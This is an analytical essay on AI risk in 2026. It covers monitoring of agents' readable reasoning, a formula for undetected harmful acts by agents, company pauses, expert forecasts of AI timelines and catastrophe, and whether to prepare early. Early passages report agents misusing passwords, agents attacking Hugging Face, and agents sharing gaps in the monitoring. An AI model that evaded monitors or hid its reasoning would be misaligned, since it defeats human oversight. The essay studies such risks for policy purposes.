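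METR found that four companies' best current models could not carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor that reads the reasoning has a good chance of noticing trouble. Developers could lose this advantage if they trained models to make their reasoning look innocent, or adopted designs that let models reason without words.

Dependence on agents gives them a further opportunity, because it makes people reluctant to switch them off. Suppose a company's agents maintain its software, and an alert suggests that one of them has misused a password. If staff stop every agent while they investigate, the company loses a week's work. If the alert is ambiguous, as most are, a sensible manager may let the agents continue. OpenAI's staff made a similar choice in June, when they saw signs of a break-in and advised that the test could go on. Banks and welfare offices that depend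 on software face the same problem on a larger scale, because their customers also suffer when it stops.

Outsiders have little say in how companies use AI internally. 80,000 Hours noted in May that transparency laws in California, New York and the European Union applied only when a company began selling a model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei now wants American law to require a risk assessment before each new training run and before a company uses a new model internally.

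### How the factors multiply

An invented example shows how the danger can grow even while each agent becomes safer. For a company that runs many agents,

Undetected harmful acts = runs × rate of attempts × share missed

A run is one agent working on one task. Suppose a company starts one million runs a month, an agent attempts something harmful in 1 run in 100,000, and the company's monitoring misses 5% of those attempts. That makes ten attempts a month, and the monitoring misses one every two months on average.

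A year later, the company starts 20 million runs a month. Its training has improved, so an agent now attempts harm in only 1 run in 200,000. That still makes 100 attempts a month, and 5 go unnoticed. This is ten times as many as before, even though an agent is half as likely to attempt harm on a given run. To get back to 0.5 a month, the company would have to miss only 0.5% of attempts instead of 5%.

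A twentyfold increase is not far-fetched, given the growth OpenAI reported in six months, although OpenAI counted text and not runs.

The factors can also affect one another. Suppose the original company penalises agents whenever it catches them, and this halves the attempts but makes the rest harder to see, so monitoring misses 15% of them. With one million runs, there are five attempts a month and 0.75 go unnoticed, more than before. The company would see fewer incidents and might conclude that the penalty had worked.

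The formula leaves out how severe each act is. It counts a false tip to the police and the theft of a model's weights as one act each, so it doesn't measure what longer tasks and better research would enable an agent to do. A company could halve the number of undetected acts and still be in more danger if its agents had become capable of far worse ones.

The formula also treats every run as separate. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents shared what they found. If one agent finds a gap in the monitoring and tells the others, the share of acts that go undetected rises for all of them at once, and several small acts can add up to a large one. The formula ignores delay too, counting an act as detected even if staff find it a week later.

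Nobody knows the factors' true values. Companies can measure attempts in tests, but agents may behave differently in real work, and nobody has a list of the acts that monitoring missed. It is easier to judge whether each factor is rising or falling.

| Factor | What would lower it | Direction in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Fewer agents on sensitive systems, or limits on computing power for AI research | Rising fast |
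| Rate of attempts | Better checks in training, credit for admitting failure, tasks that have a legitimate solution | Falling in some tests, but harder tasks push it up |
| Share missed | Monitoring of every run, readable reasoning, enough staff to follow up alerts | Unclear. Companies have added monitoring, while models have become better at recognising tests |
| Severity of each act | Narrow permissions, isolated computers, approval by two people, slower gains in ability | Rising, as agents finish longer tasks with wider access |

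### Competition between companies and states

Most of these remedies take time or money, so a company that adopts them alone may fall behind. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies described this problem in a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then be too fast for people to understand or control the results. They added that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

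The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical tools and institutions that a deliberate slowdown would require, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 1*, the letter later passed 1,290 signatures, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The signatories were under competitive pressure and wanted a way to relieve it, whereas people who would rather not slow down can use that pressure as a convenient excuse.

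Anthropic tested how much one company could do alone. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. According to UA.News, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow.

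As an experiment, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Both delays are meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next.

The AI Futures Project used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of each measure. Lifland reports that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is presumably so small because the company's other research continues during the delay and can improve the training run before it starts.

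Waiting periods would have a larger effect, because they apply again with each new model. If Anthropic kept the 14-day rule throughout rapid self-improvement, full automation of AI research would come an estimated two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work an estimated four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months. These are middle values from very wide ranges, and they depend on assumptions about how much AI speeds up research. The AI Futures Project also proposes a far longer delay, putting off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

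A delay can do more than add calendar time. If Anthropic's engineers spend six weeks making weights harder to steal and agents easier to monitor, they reduce the share of harmful acts that go unnoticed and the damage those acts could do. UA.News reports that the company has fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers. That work could matter more than the two or three days, but outsiders can't measure it well.

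Critics found the measures far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says that Amodei is offering to slow to about 85, but that the driver needs to stop.

Another complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that only the company knew the original date, and that it had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. The essay accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees could settle such questions, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun to work with some. But a company can't learn from its own evaluators what its rivals are doing.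 Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than a series of separate decisions to slow down.

Fudan University describes a proposal for a joint pause, in which leading laboratories in several countries would stop at the same time, on the same conditions and with effective verification. If only one laboratory stopped, it would fall behind without making the world much safer, because the others would carry on.

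Competition between states makes such a pause harder to arrange. In April, Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* put the American lead over China in AI at about seven months and attributed it to having roughly ten times as much computing power. If the United States alone slowed down by more than seven months, it would lose its lead. Amodei accepts this limit and opposes a full stop partly because of it. Lifland thinks researchers need many years, not one or two, to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, so he would pause as soon as possible and use the pause to seek an agreement with China. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

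## What the forecasts say and how far to trust them

How long a pause would have to last depends partly on when dangerous AI will arrive. Researchers and forecasters have published many estimates of that date and of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. News reports often mix the two, but a near date for capable AI doesn't by itself make disaster likely. A forecaster can expect superintelligence by 2030 and also expect people to keep control of it.

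### When forecasters expect capable AI

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the third survey. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers answered it, all of whom had recently published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. The main question was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone used them that way. AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. The fourth survey's results given here come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

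*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports predictions from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Panellists predicted when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. The Institute defined AGI as AI on sale that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, for at most five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100.

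In October 2026, the online publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a lower standard of AGI, a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% said AGI already exists. That is only 23 people, and even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

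*The AI expectations gap*, which Anthropic published the same month, compares the views of the company's staff with those of American adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do but disagreed about what it would do next.

Informed people still disagree widely about how soon AI will surpass human experts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. AI's progress in mathematics had since persuaded him that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious, giving about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

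| Who answered | When | Milestone | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,714 of the AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI researchers, from a survey of 1,580 | December 2024 | The same | 50% chance by 2042 |
| The Institute's experts | April and May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
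| The Institute's superforecasters | April and May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, on the same condition |
| Anthropic staff and US adults | August 2026 | AI is capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% of staff and 39% of adults expect it |
| 103 AI researchers | October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | 22% say it already does, and 24% more say within two years |
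| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

### How likely they think a catastrophe is

AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The main version of the question had no deadline. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 forecasting tournament whose participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

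The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a "catastrophe" as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause such a catastrophe under two scenarios for progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

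Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). In an interview with the non-profit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that he gave no time limit. In the same interview series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The Cybernews figure comes from Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

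| Who answered | When | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | The same | Median 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
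| The Institute's experts | May and June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills everyone within ten years | More than 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | The same | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| 103 AI researchers | October 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe this century | More than four in ten give it at least 10% |
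| Geoffrey Irving | Autumn 2026 | Extinction, with no time limit | About 50% |

Small reporting errors can change these forecasts considerably. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* correctly gives Hubinger's estimate as covering the next decade, but its summary says "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to little more than four.

### Why the numbers differ

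The wording of a question alone can change a forecast by decades. In 2024, researchers asked when machines could do every task gave a 50% chance by 2042, while those asked about every occupation gave a 50% chance by 2098, even though occupations are made up of tasks. In 2023, some respondents named the year by which the chance would reach 50%, while others estimated the chance by specific years that AI Impacts had chosen. The first method put machines that can do every task 17 years away, and the second put them 34 years away.

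Definitions of disaster vary as much. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. A financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, so this result is less alarming than it sounds next to the Institute's. The format of a question also matters. Portfolio reports that when a separate study let more than 4,000 AI researchers name their main worry in their own words, only 3% named existential risk. People may think extinction is possible without it being the first worry that occurs to them.

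The results also depend on who responds. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, refused to take part in the 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of its questions take the existential threat for granted. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that four differently worded questions gave similar results, and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The completion rate addresses the concern that sceptics gave up halfway, but it doesn't account for people who, like Dietterich, declined to start.

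Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied. Of those who answered the extinction questions, 51% gave a chance of at least 10%. If none of the people who didn't reply would have given so high a chance, the share among everyone invited would be about 5%. That is an extreme assumption, and in 2023 most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, but the views of those who didn't reply are unknown. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because researchers at frontier companies publish less than they used to and the survey probably reached too few of them.

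Self-selection is much stronger in some other groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50% to a version of the AI Impacts question before hearing the speakers. That was ten times the AI researchers' median in 2023. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

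Forecasters have no past cases to count, a deeper problem that better surveys would not solve. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from millions of houses, but nobody has a record of societies that built superintelligence. Forecasters have to choose a comparison instead. Someone who compares AI to electricity will expect slow change and time to adapt, while someone who compares AI and humans to humans and chimpanzees will expect the more intelligent party to take over.

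They also disagree about what would follow if capable AI arrived. Leaving aside harm from weaker systems,

Chance of catastrophe = chance that capable AI arrives × chance of catastrophe if it does

Suppose one person thinks capable AI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 5% chance of causing catastrophe if it does. Another puts those chances at 10% and 45%. Both put the overall chance of catastrophe at 4.5%, but if capable AI were built by then, the first person's estimate would rise only to 5%, while the second's would rise to 45%. The Institute's experts are more like the first person. Even when they assumed AI as good as the best humans by 2030, their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 was 10%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone.

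### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to locate such disagreements systematically, using nearly eight years of interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives. They released the study in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026.

Two language models independently split each guest's arguments into premises, including unstated ones, and a third combined the results. Each premise was a fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. The models then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other speakers, and found that 82% of the 9,182 pairs were contradictory. Finally, they searched each contradictory pair for root disagreements, meaning those that did not simply follow from another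 disagreement.

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises in the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The speakers used facts constantly but disagreed about them much less often than that would suggest. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

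Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. They did not check how the models determined which premises clashed, and podcast guests may not argue like other experts. But opposing experts who debated one another for months in an earlier project also disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. They barely moved towards each other, even though a dispute about forecasts should be easier to settle than one about values, since evidence can bear on a forecast more directly.

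### The record on AI progress

Estimates of when AI will match people have moved much closer since 2022, as the four AI Impacts surveys show.

| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

For tasks, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 while only eight years passed. Individual forecasters have been less steady. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) finds that they mostly moved their dates closer in 2023 and 2024 and further away in 2025. Everyone who changed their dates between January and April 2026 moved them closer again. The AI Futures Project's November update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

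A forecaster who expects to revise her forecast in a particular direction should do so now. The steady movement in the surveys therefore suggests that researchers were too cautious for years. Individual researchers also seem to react strongly to the latest models, since their forecasts swing.

Forecasters have usually underestimated AI on questions that have since been resolved. In 2025 the Institute's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter of experts gave 81% and the most pessimistic quarter 30%. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis settled the question about 13 years before the deadline. This is evidence against the 30% estimate, though one event can't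 prove it wrong.

Posts by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) describe two more cases in which experts underestimated AI progress. Experts in the 2022 tournament gave probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores AI reached on three standard tests by mid-2025. Superforecasters underestimated progress even more. In a separate study, most biosecurity experts did not expect AI to pass one important threshold before 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert expected AI to manage software tasks of 3 hours and 24 minutes with 80% reliability by December. AI had nearly reached that level by 8 May, before the survey had closed, when METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

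The superforecasters who gave the lowest odds of extinction were also the least accurate about AI progress. This weakens the case for their estimate somewhat, but people can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right about what it will do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that superforecasters stay accurate over several years in geopolitics, though that field has many past cases to learn from.

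Forecasters have also predicted advances too early. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, and by 2023 researchers had pushed back the dates for 15 of the 18 milestones they had estimated in 2016. According to Wladawsky-Berger, industry leaders were predicting human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. In November 2026, AI still fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Most of the forecasts that underestimated the pace of progress concerned tests and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so they are less useful for judging when AI will be able to do every job.

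### Whether anyone has tested forecasts of harm

Nobody has been able to test a forecast of AI catastrophe, and even ten safe years would do little to show which forecasters are right. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, another gives 0.1%, and an observer trusts them equally. If humanity survives the decade, the observer should raise her confidence in the second forecaster only from 50% to about 53%, because the first also gave survival a 90% chance.

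Forecasts of smaller disasters can be checked sooner. The Institute's median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The superforecasters give 70% and the public 35%. The experts put roughly a 15% chance on such an event before the end of 2031, a quarter of their total, so five years without one would also be consistent with their forecast.

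The experts' forecast for cybercrime can be checked sooner, against the FBI's figure for 2026. Victims reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025. For 2026, the experts expect $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. But the FBI's figure will also include plenty of fraud that has nothing to do with AI.

A clear event can still leave a forecast unresolved. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

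### Whether the percentages mean anything

Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP in an article carried by Gulf News that percentages for AI doom are "absolutely unscientific". This is hard to dispute, because there are no past cases, no agreed method and no test for such estimates. Hinton also called them wild guesses on CNN. Abbass nonetheless wants governments to regulate AI in a way that can change as it develops, and he thinks the situation is still controllable.

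The usual reply is that anyone making a decision relies on a probability, stated or not. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a $10 trillion disaster. It is worth its cost if the disaster is more than 0.2% likely, because half of 0.2% of $10 trillion is $10 billion. A government that rejects the measure because it considers the disaster too unlikely is acting as if the chance were below 0.2%.

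So a government only has to judge whether the risk is above or below 0.2%, which is much easier than finding the exact figure. Every estimate of extinction in the table is above 0.2%, though Ng's estimate of 1 in 10 million, for a single scenario, is far below it. If the measure cost $1 trillion instead, the threshold would be 20%. Hinton's and Irving's estimates would then be on opposite sides of it, and nobody has a track record that shows whose guess to trust.

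## Whether a distant risk can be left for later

Even if the sceptics are right that dangerous AI is decades away, governments, companies and researchers would still have to decide when to start preparing for it. Many sceptics would wait. The right time to start depends on how far off the danger is, how long preparation takes, how much early work would achieve and what people would give up to do it.

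### The case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson made the fullest case for waiting in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a 2022 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that engineers have usually learned to control a system by studying in detail how it works, which they can't do before it exists. Money set aside for research can also grow in the meantime. At 5% a year above inflation, $10 billion would become about $26.5 billion in 20 years, which would pay for far more research, and researchers could then study real machines.

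Hanson also expects ordinary checks to keep working. If an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending them to passengers, the taxi company would notice and replace it. An AI that ran a company might stop obeying the investors, but human managers sometimes do that too, and he sees no reason to fear it more from a machine. Liability insurance could compensate bystanders.

All this assumes that AI improves gradually and that many suppliers have systems of similar ability. In Overcoming Bias' *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, Hanson accepts that early work could make sense if a sudden leap in ability, or "foom", might soon make one AI more powerful than the rest of the world combined. He considers that very unlikely. But however fast or slowly AI improves, no insurer could compensate people for a permanent loss of control.

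Others would wait because they expect plenty of chances to step in later. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call these chances checkpoints. People could decline to build a superintelligence, keep it away from weapons, avoid automating the whole economy or switch the machine off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues reply that checkpoints are much more promising before a superintelligence exists than after, when it might deceive or persuade the people in charge of them. People also have to recognise a checkpoint when they reach one, and OpenAI's staff failed to do so when they let the ExploitGym test continue.

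Hanson's argument is weaker after the attacks of 2026 than it was in 2022, when he wrote that no recent system seemed "remotely inclined to mount a coup". Some of the details about real systems that people wanted to wait for are now available to study.

### How long preparation takes

Stuart Russell gave the best-known reply in October 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He argues that when to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on it, because nobody could know in advance how long the work would take. Russell also rejects Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars, because companies are already putting huge resources into making AI more capable. He thinks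 a closer comparison is a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

Russell's asteroid comparison makes early work on AI risk look easier than it is. Engineers would know what they had to deflect, whereas Hanson complains that nobody knows what a dangerous AI will look like. Russell shows that a distant date is not a sufficient reason to wait, but he does not show that early work would succeed.

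Some kinds of preparation take years however much money is available. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that some work on large risks is worth more if done early and some if done late. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), he lists slow projects such as founding a research field, training students and building an organisation. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what he meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help.

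Even if the danger is distant, people might therefore still have reason to act now, but in different ways. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, building a strong AI safety community in China is more valuable if dangerous AI is far off, partly because building one will probably take a long time. Detailed plans that use today's safety techniques are most valuable if the danger is near, presumably because they would otherwise go out of date.

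Governments also can't wait until they know the date. Ord thinks the uncertainty is unlikely to clear up until the events are upon us, when only crude responses will be possible. He compares a minister who picks the most comfortable forecast to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Ord isn't convinced that the danger is close. His middle estimate for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned is 2038, with an 80% range of three to a hundred years.

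The meaning of "distant" has also changed. In *"Long" Timelines to Advanced AI Have Gotten Crazy Short* (2025), Toner recalls that before ChatGPT, one side of the debate said extremely advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, so preparation should start at once. The other side saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30 years and wanted to concentrate on existing problems. Ord points out that many people who call such AI far off now mean 10 or 20 years, which used to be the timeline given as a reason to hurry.

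### A worked example

An invented example combines these considerations. Suppose dangerous systems are at least ten years away and preparing for them takes ten years. When they arrive, the chance of disaster is 20% without preparation and 10% with it. A government can start now or wait for a clear warning. There is a 10% chance that the warning will come less than ten years before the systems do, which is too late to finish preparing.

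A government that starts now faces a 10% chance of disaster. One that waits has a 90% chance of finishing in time and a 10% chance of being unprepared, so its overall risk is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20%, or 11%. Starting now removes one percentage point of risk:

Risk removed by starting now = chance that the warning comes too late × reduction in risk from being prepared

If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, lowering its probability by one percentage point is worth $100 billion. A government that waits will usually have to pay for preparation later anyway, so the $100 billion should be compared with the extra cost of starting early, including the returns the money could have earned.

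| Version of the example | Chance that the warning comes too late | Reduction in risk from early work | Risk removed by starting now | Value of starting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 10 points | 1 point | $100 billion |
| People are almost certain to get a long warning | 1% | 10 points | 0.1 point | $10 billion |
| Most early work turns out to be useless | 10% | 2 points | 0.2 point | $20 billion |
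| A late warning is as likely as a timely one | 50% | 10 points | 5 points | $500 billion |

If starting now costs an extra $50 billion, it is worth doing in the original example and when a late warning is likely, but not when a long warning is almost certain or most early work is useless. If it costs an extra $1 trillion, it is not worth doing in any of these cases. Starting now may also create new dangers. If early rules left one company in control of AI, and this raised the chance of some other disaster by two percentage points, the rules would do more harm than good in the original example.

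The example assumes that half-finished preparation is worthless, which is too strict. If five years of work gives some protection, a late start is less disastrous. Partial protection also matters if dangerous systems might arrive in five years. Nobody could finish preparing by then, but a government that started now would get further than one that waited.

Whether the risk can be left for later depends largely on whether people will get a warning and recognise it. A commenter in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a discussion on LessWrong, says that waiting makes much more sense if there will be a warning and better tools later, but that a sudden leap in AI's abilities would give few visible signs beforehand. Even a visible sign may not persuade everyone. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, did not change Ng's mind. A government waiting for a warning should decide in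 advance what would count as one.

### What early rules cost

Ng told the Senate in 2023 that licensing and reporting rules could "pull up the ladder" behind the large companies that want them. The concern is reasonable, because complying with a rule often costs a small company about as much as a large one. A $2 million audit would take 0.02% of annual revenue from a company that earns $10 billion, but 40% from one that earns $5 million.

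Ng would regulate what people do with AI rather than the underlying technology. He says the same kind of electric motor can drive a blender or a weapon, so governments regulate weapons and medical devices instead of motors. He would also require more of companies with more users, so a start-up with 100 users would not face the same requirements as a company with 100 million.

A rule based on applications or numbers of users would spare small companies, but it would miss some of the danger. The research prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face had no customers, so such a rule would not have covered it. A rule for companies that train the most expensive models would have covered OpenAI and still spared small companies. Ng objects that small models can do harm too, which is a good reason to keep the rules on applications as well.

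Large companies can also shape the rules by helping to run the body that writes them. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, June 2026) sets out Google's proposal for an independent organisation, backed by the industry and overseen by the federal government. The organisation would set safety standards for frontier models and verify voluntary audits. Federal oversight could limit the companies' influence, but they might still push for standards that they already meet and their rivals don't. A company with something to hide could also decline a voluntary audit.

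Waiting could also hurt the AI industry. Russell points out that between 1991 and 2010 the world added nuclear power capacity at about a tenth of the yearly rate just before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Other causes also slowed reactor construction, but the accident turned many people against nuclear power. A serious AI accident could likewise deprive people of many of the benefits that Ng fears early regulation would delay.

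### Whether distant dangers distract from present ones

Many critics object to preparation more because it takes attention from people AI is already harming than because of its cost. They point to false information, police surveillance of vulnerable groups, and software that discriminates against job applicants or borrowers. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* examines this position. Swoboda and colleagues quote similar criticism from the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who sees warnings of doomsday as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

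El Louadi (2025) makes a recent version of this argument in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. The paper separates observable risks, such as job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power in a few companies, from speculative ones, such as misaligned superintelligence. El Louadi argues that mixing the two sends money and political attention towards rules for machines that nobody can yet describe. On this view, it also lets the biggest companies escape competition and privacy law by posing as the only credible guardians of safety, and leads the public to accept present harms in order to prevent an apocalypse.

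El Louadi doesn't measure any of these effects. The division between observable and speculative risks is also less clear than it looks, since the evidence for job losses includes a forecast that more than 300 million jobs are "at risk". The November 2025 paper lists no observed cases of misaligned superintelligence or recursive self-improvement. There are still none, but since the attacks of 2026, misaligned AI has been partly an observable risk.

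Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none considered who owns AI systems or what infrastructure they need. They argue that public attention is limited, so resources devoted to one possible future must come from another or from a present problem. This would follow if the total were fixed, but the attention and money devoted to AI have grown enormously. Concern about one danger could also lead people to learn about others.

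Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this possibility in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a uniform style, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated various dangers.

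The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. There was one hint of distraction in the second experiment, where readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result was borderline after the researchers allowed for the number of tests they had run, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Hoes had no obvious wish to defend the warnings, which she called "sci-fi doom" in a post that *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes.

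The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. They can't show how years of such headlines affect people, or what happens to budgets and laws. Participants could rate every danger highly, but a parliament with time to debate only one bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention among the questions the experiments leave open.

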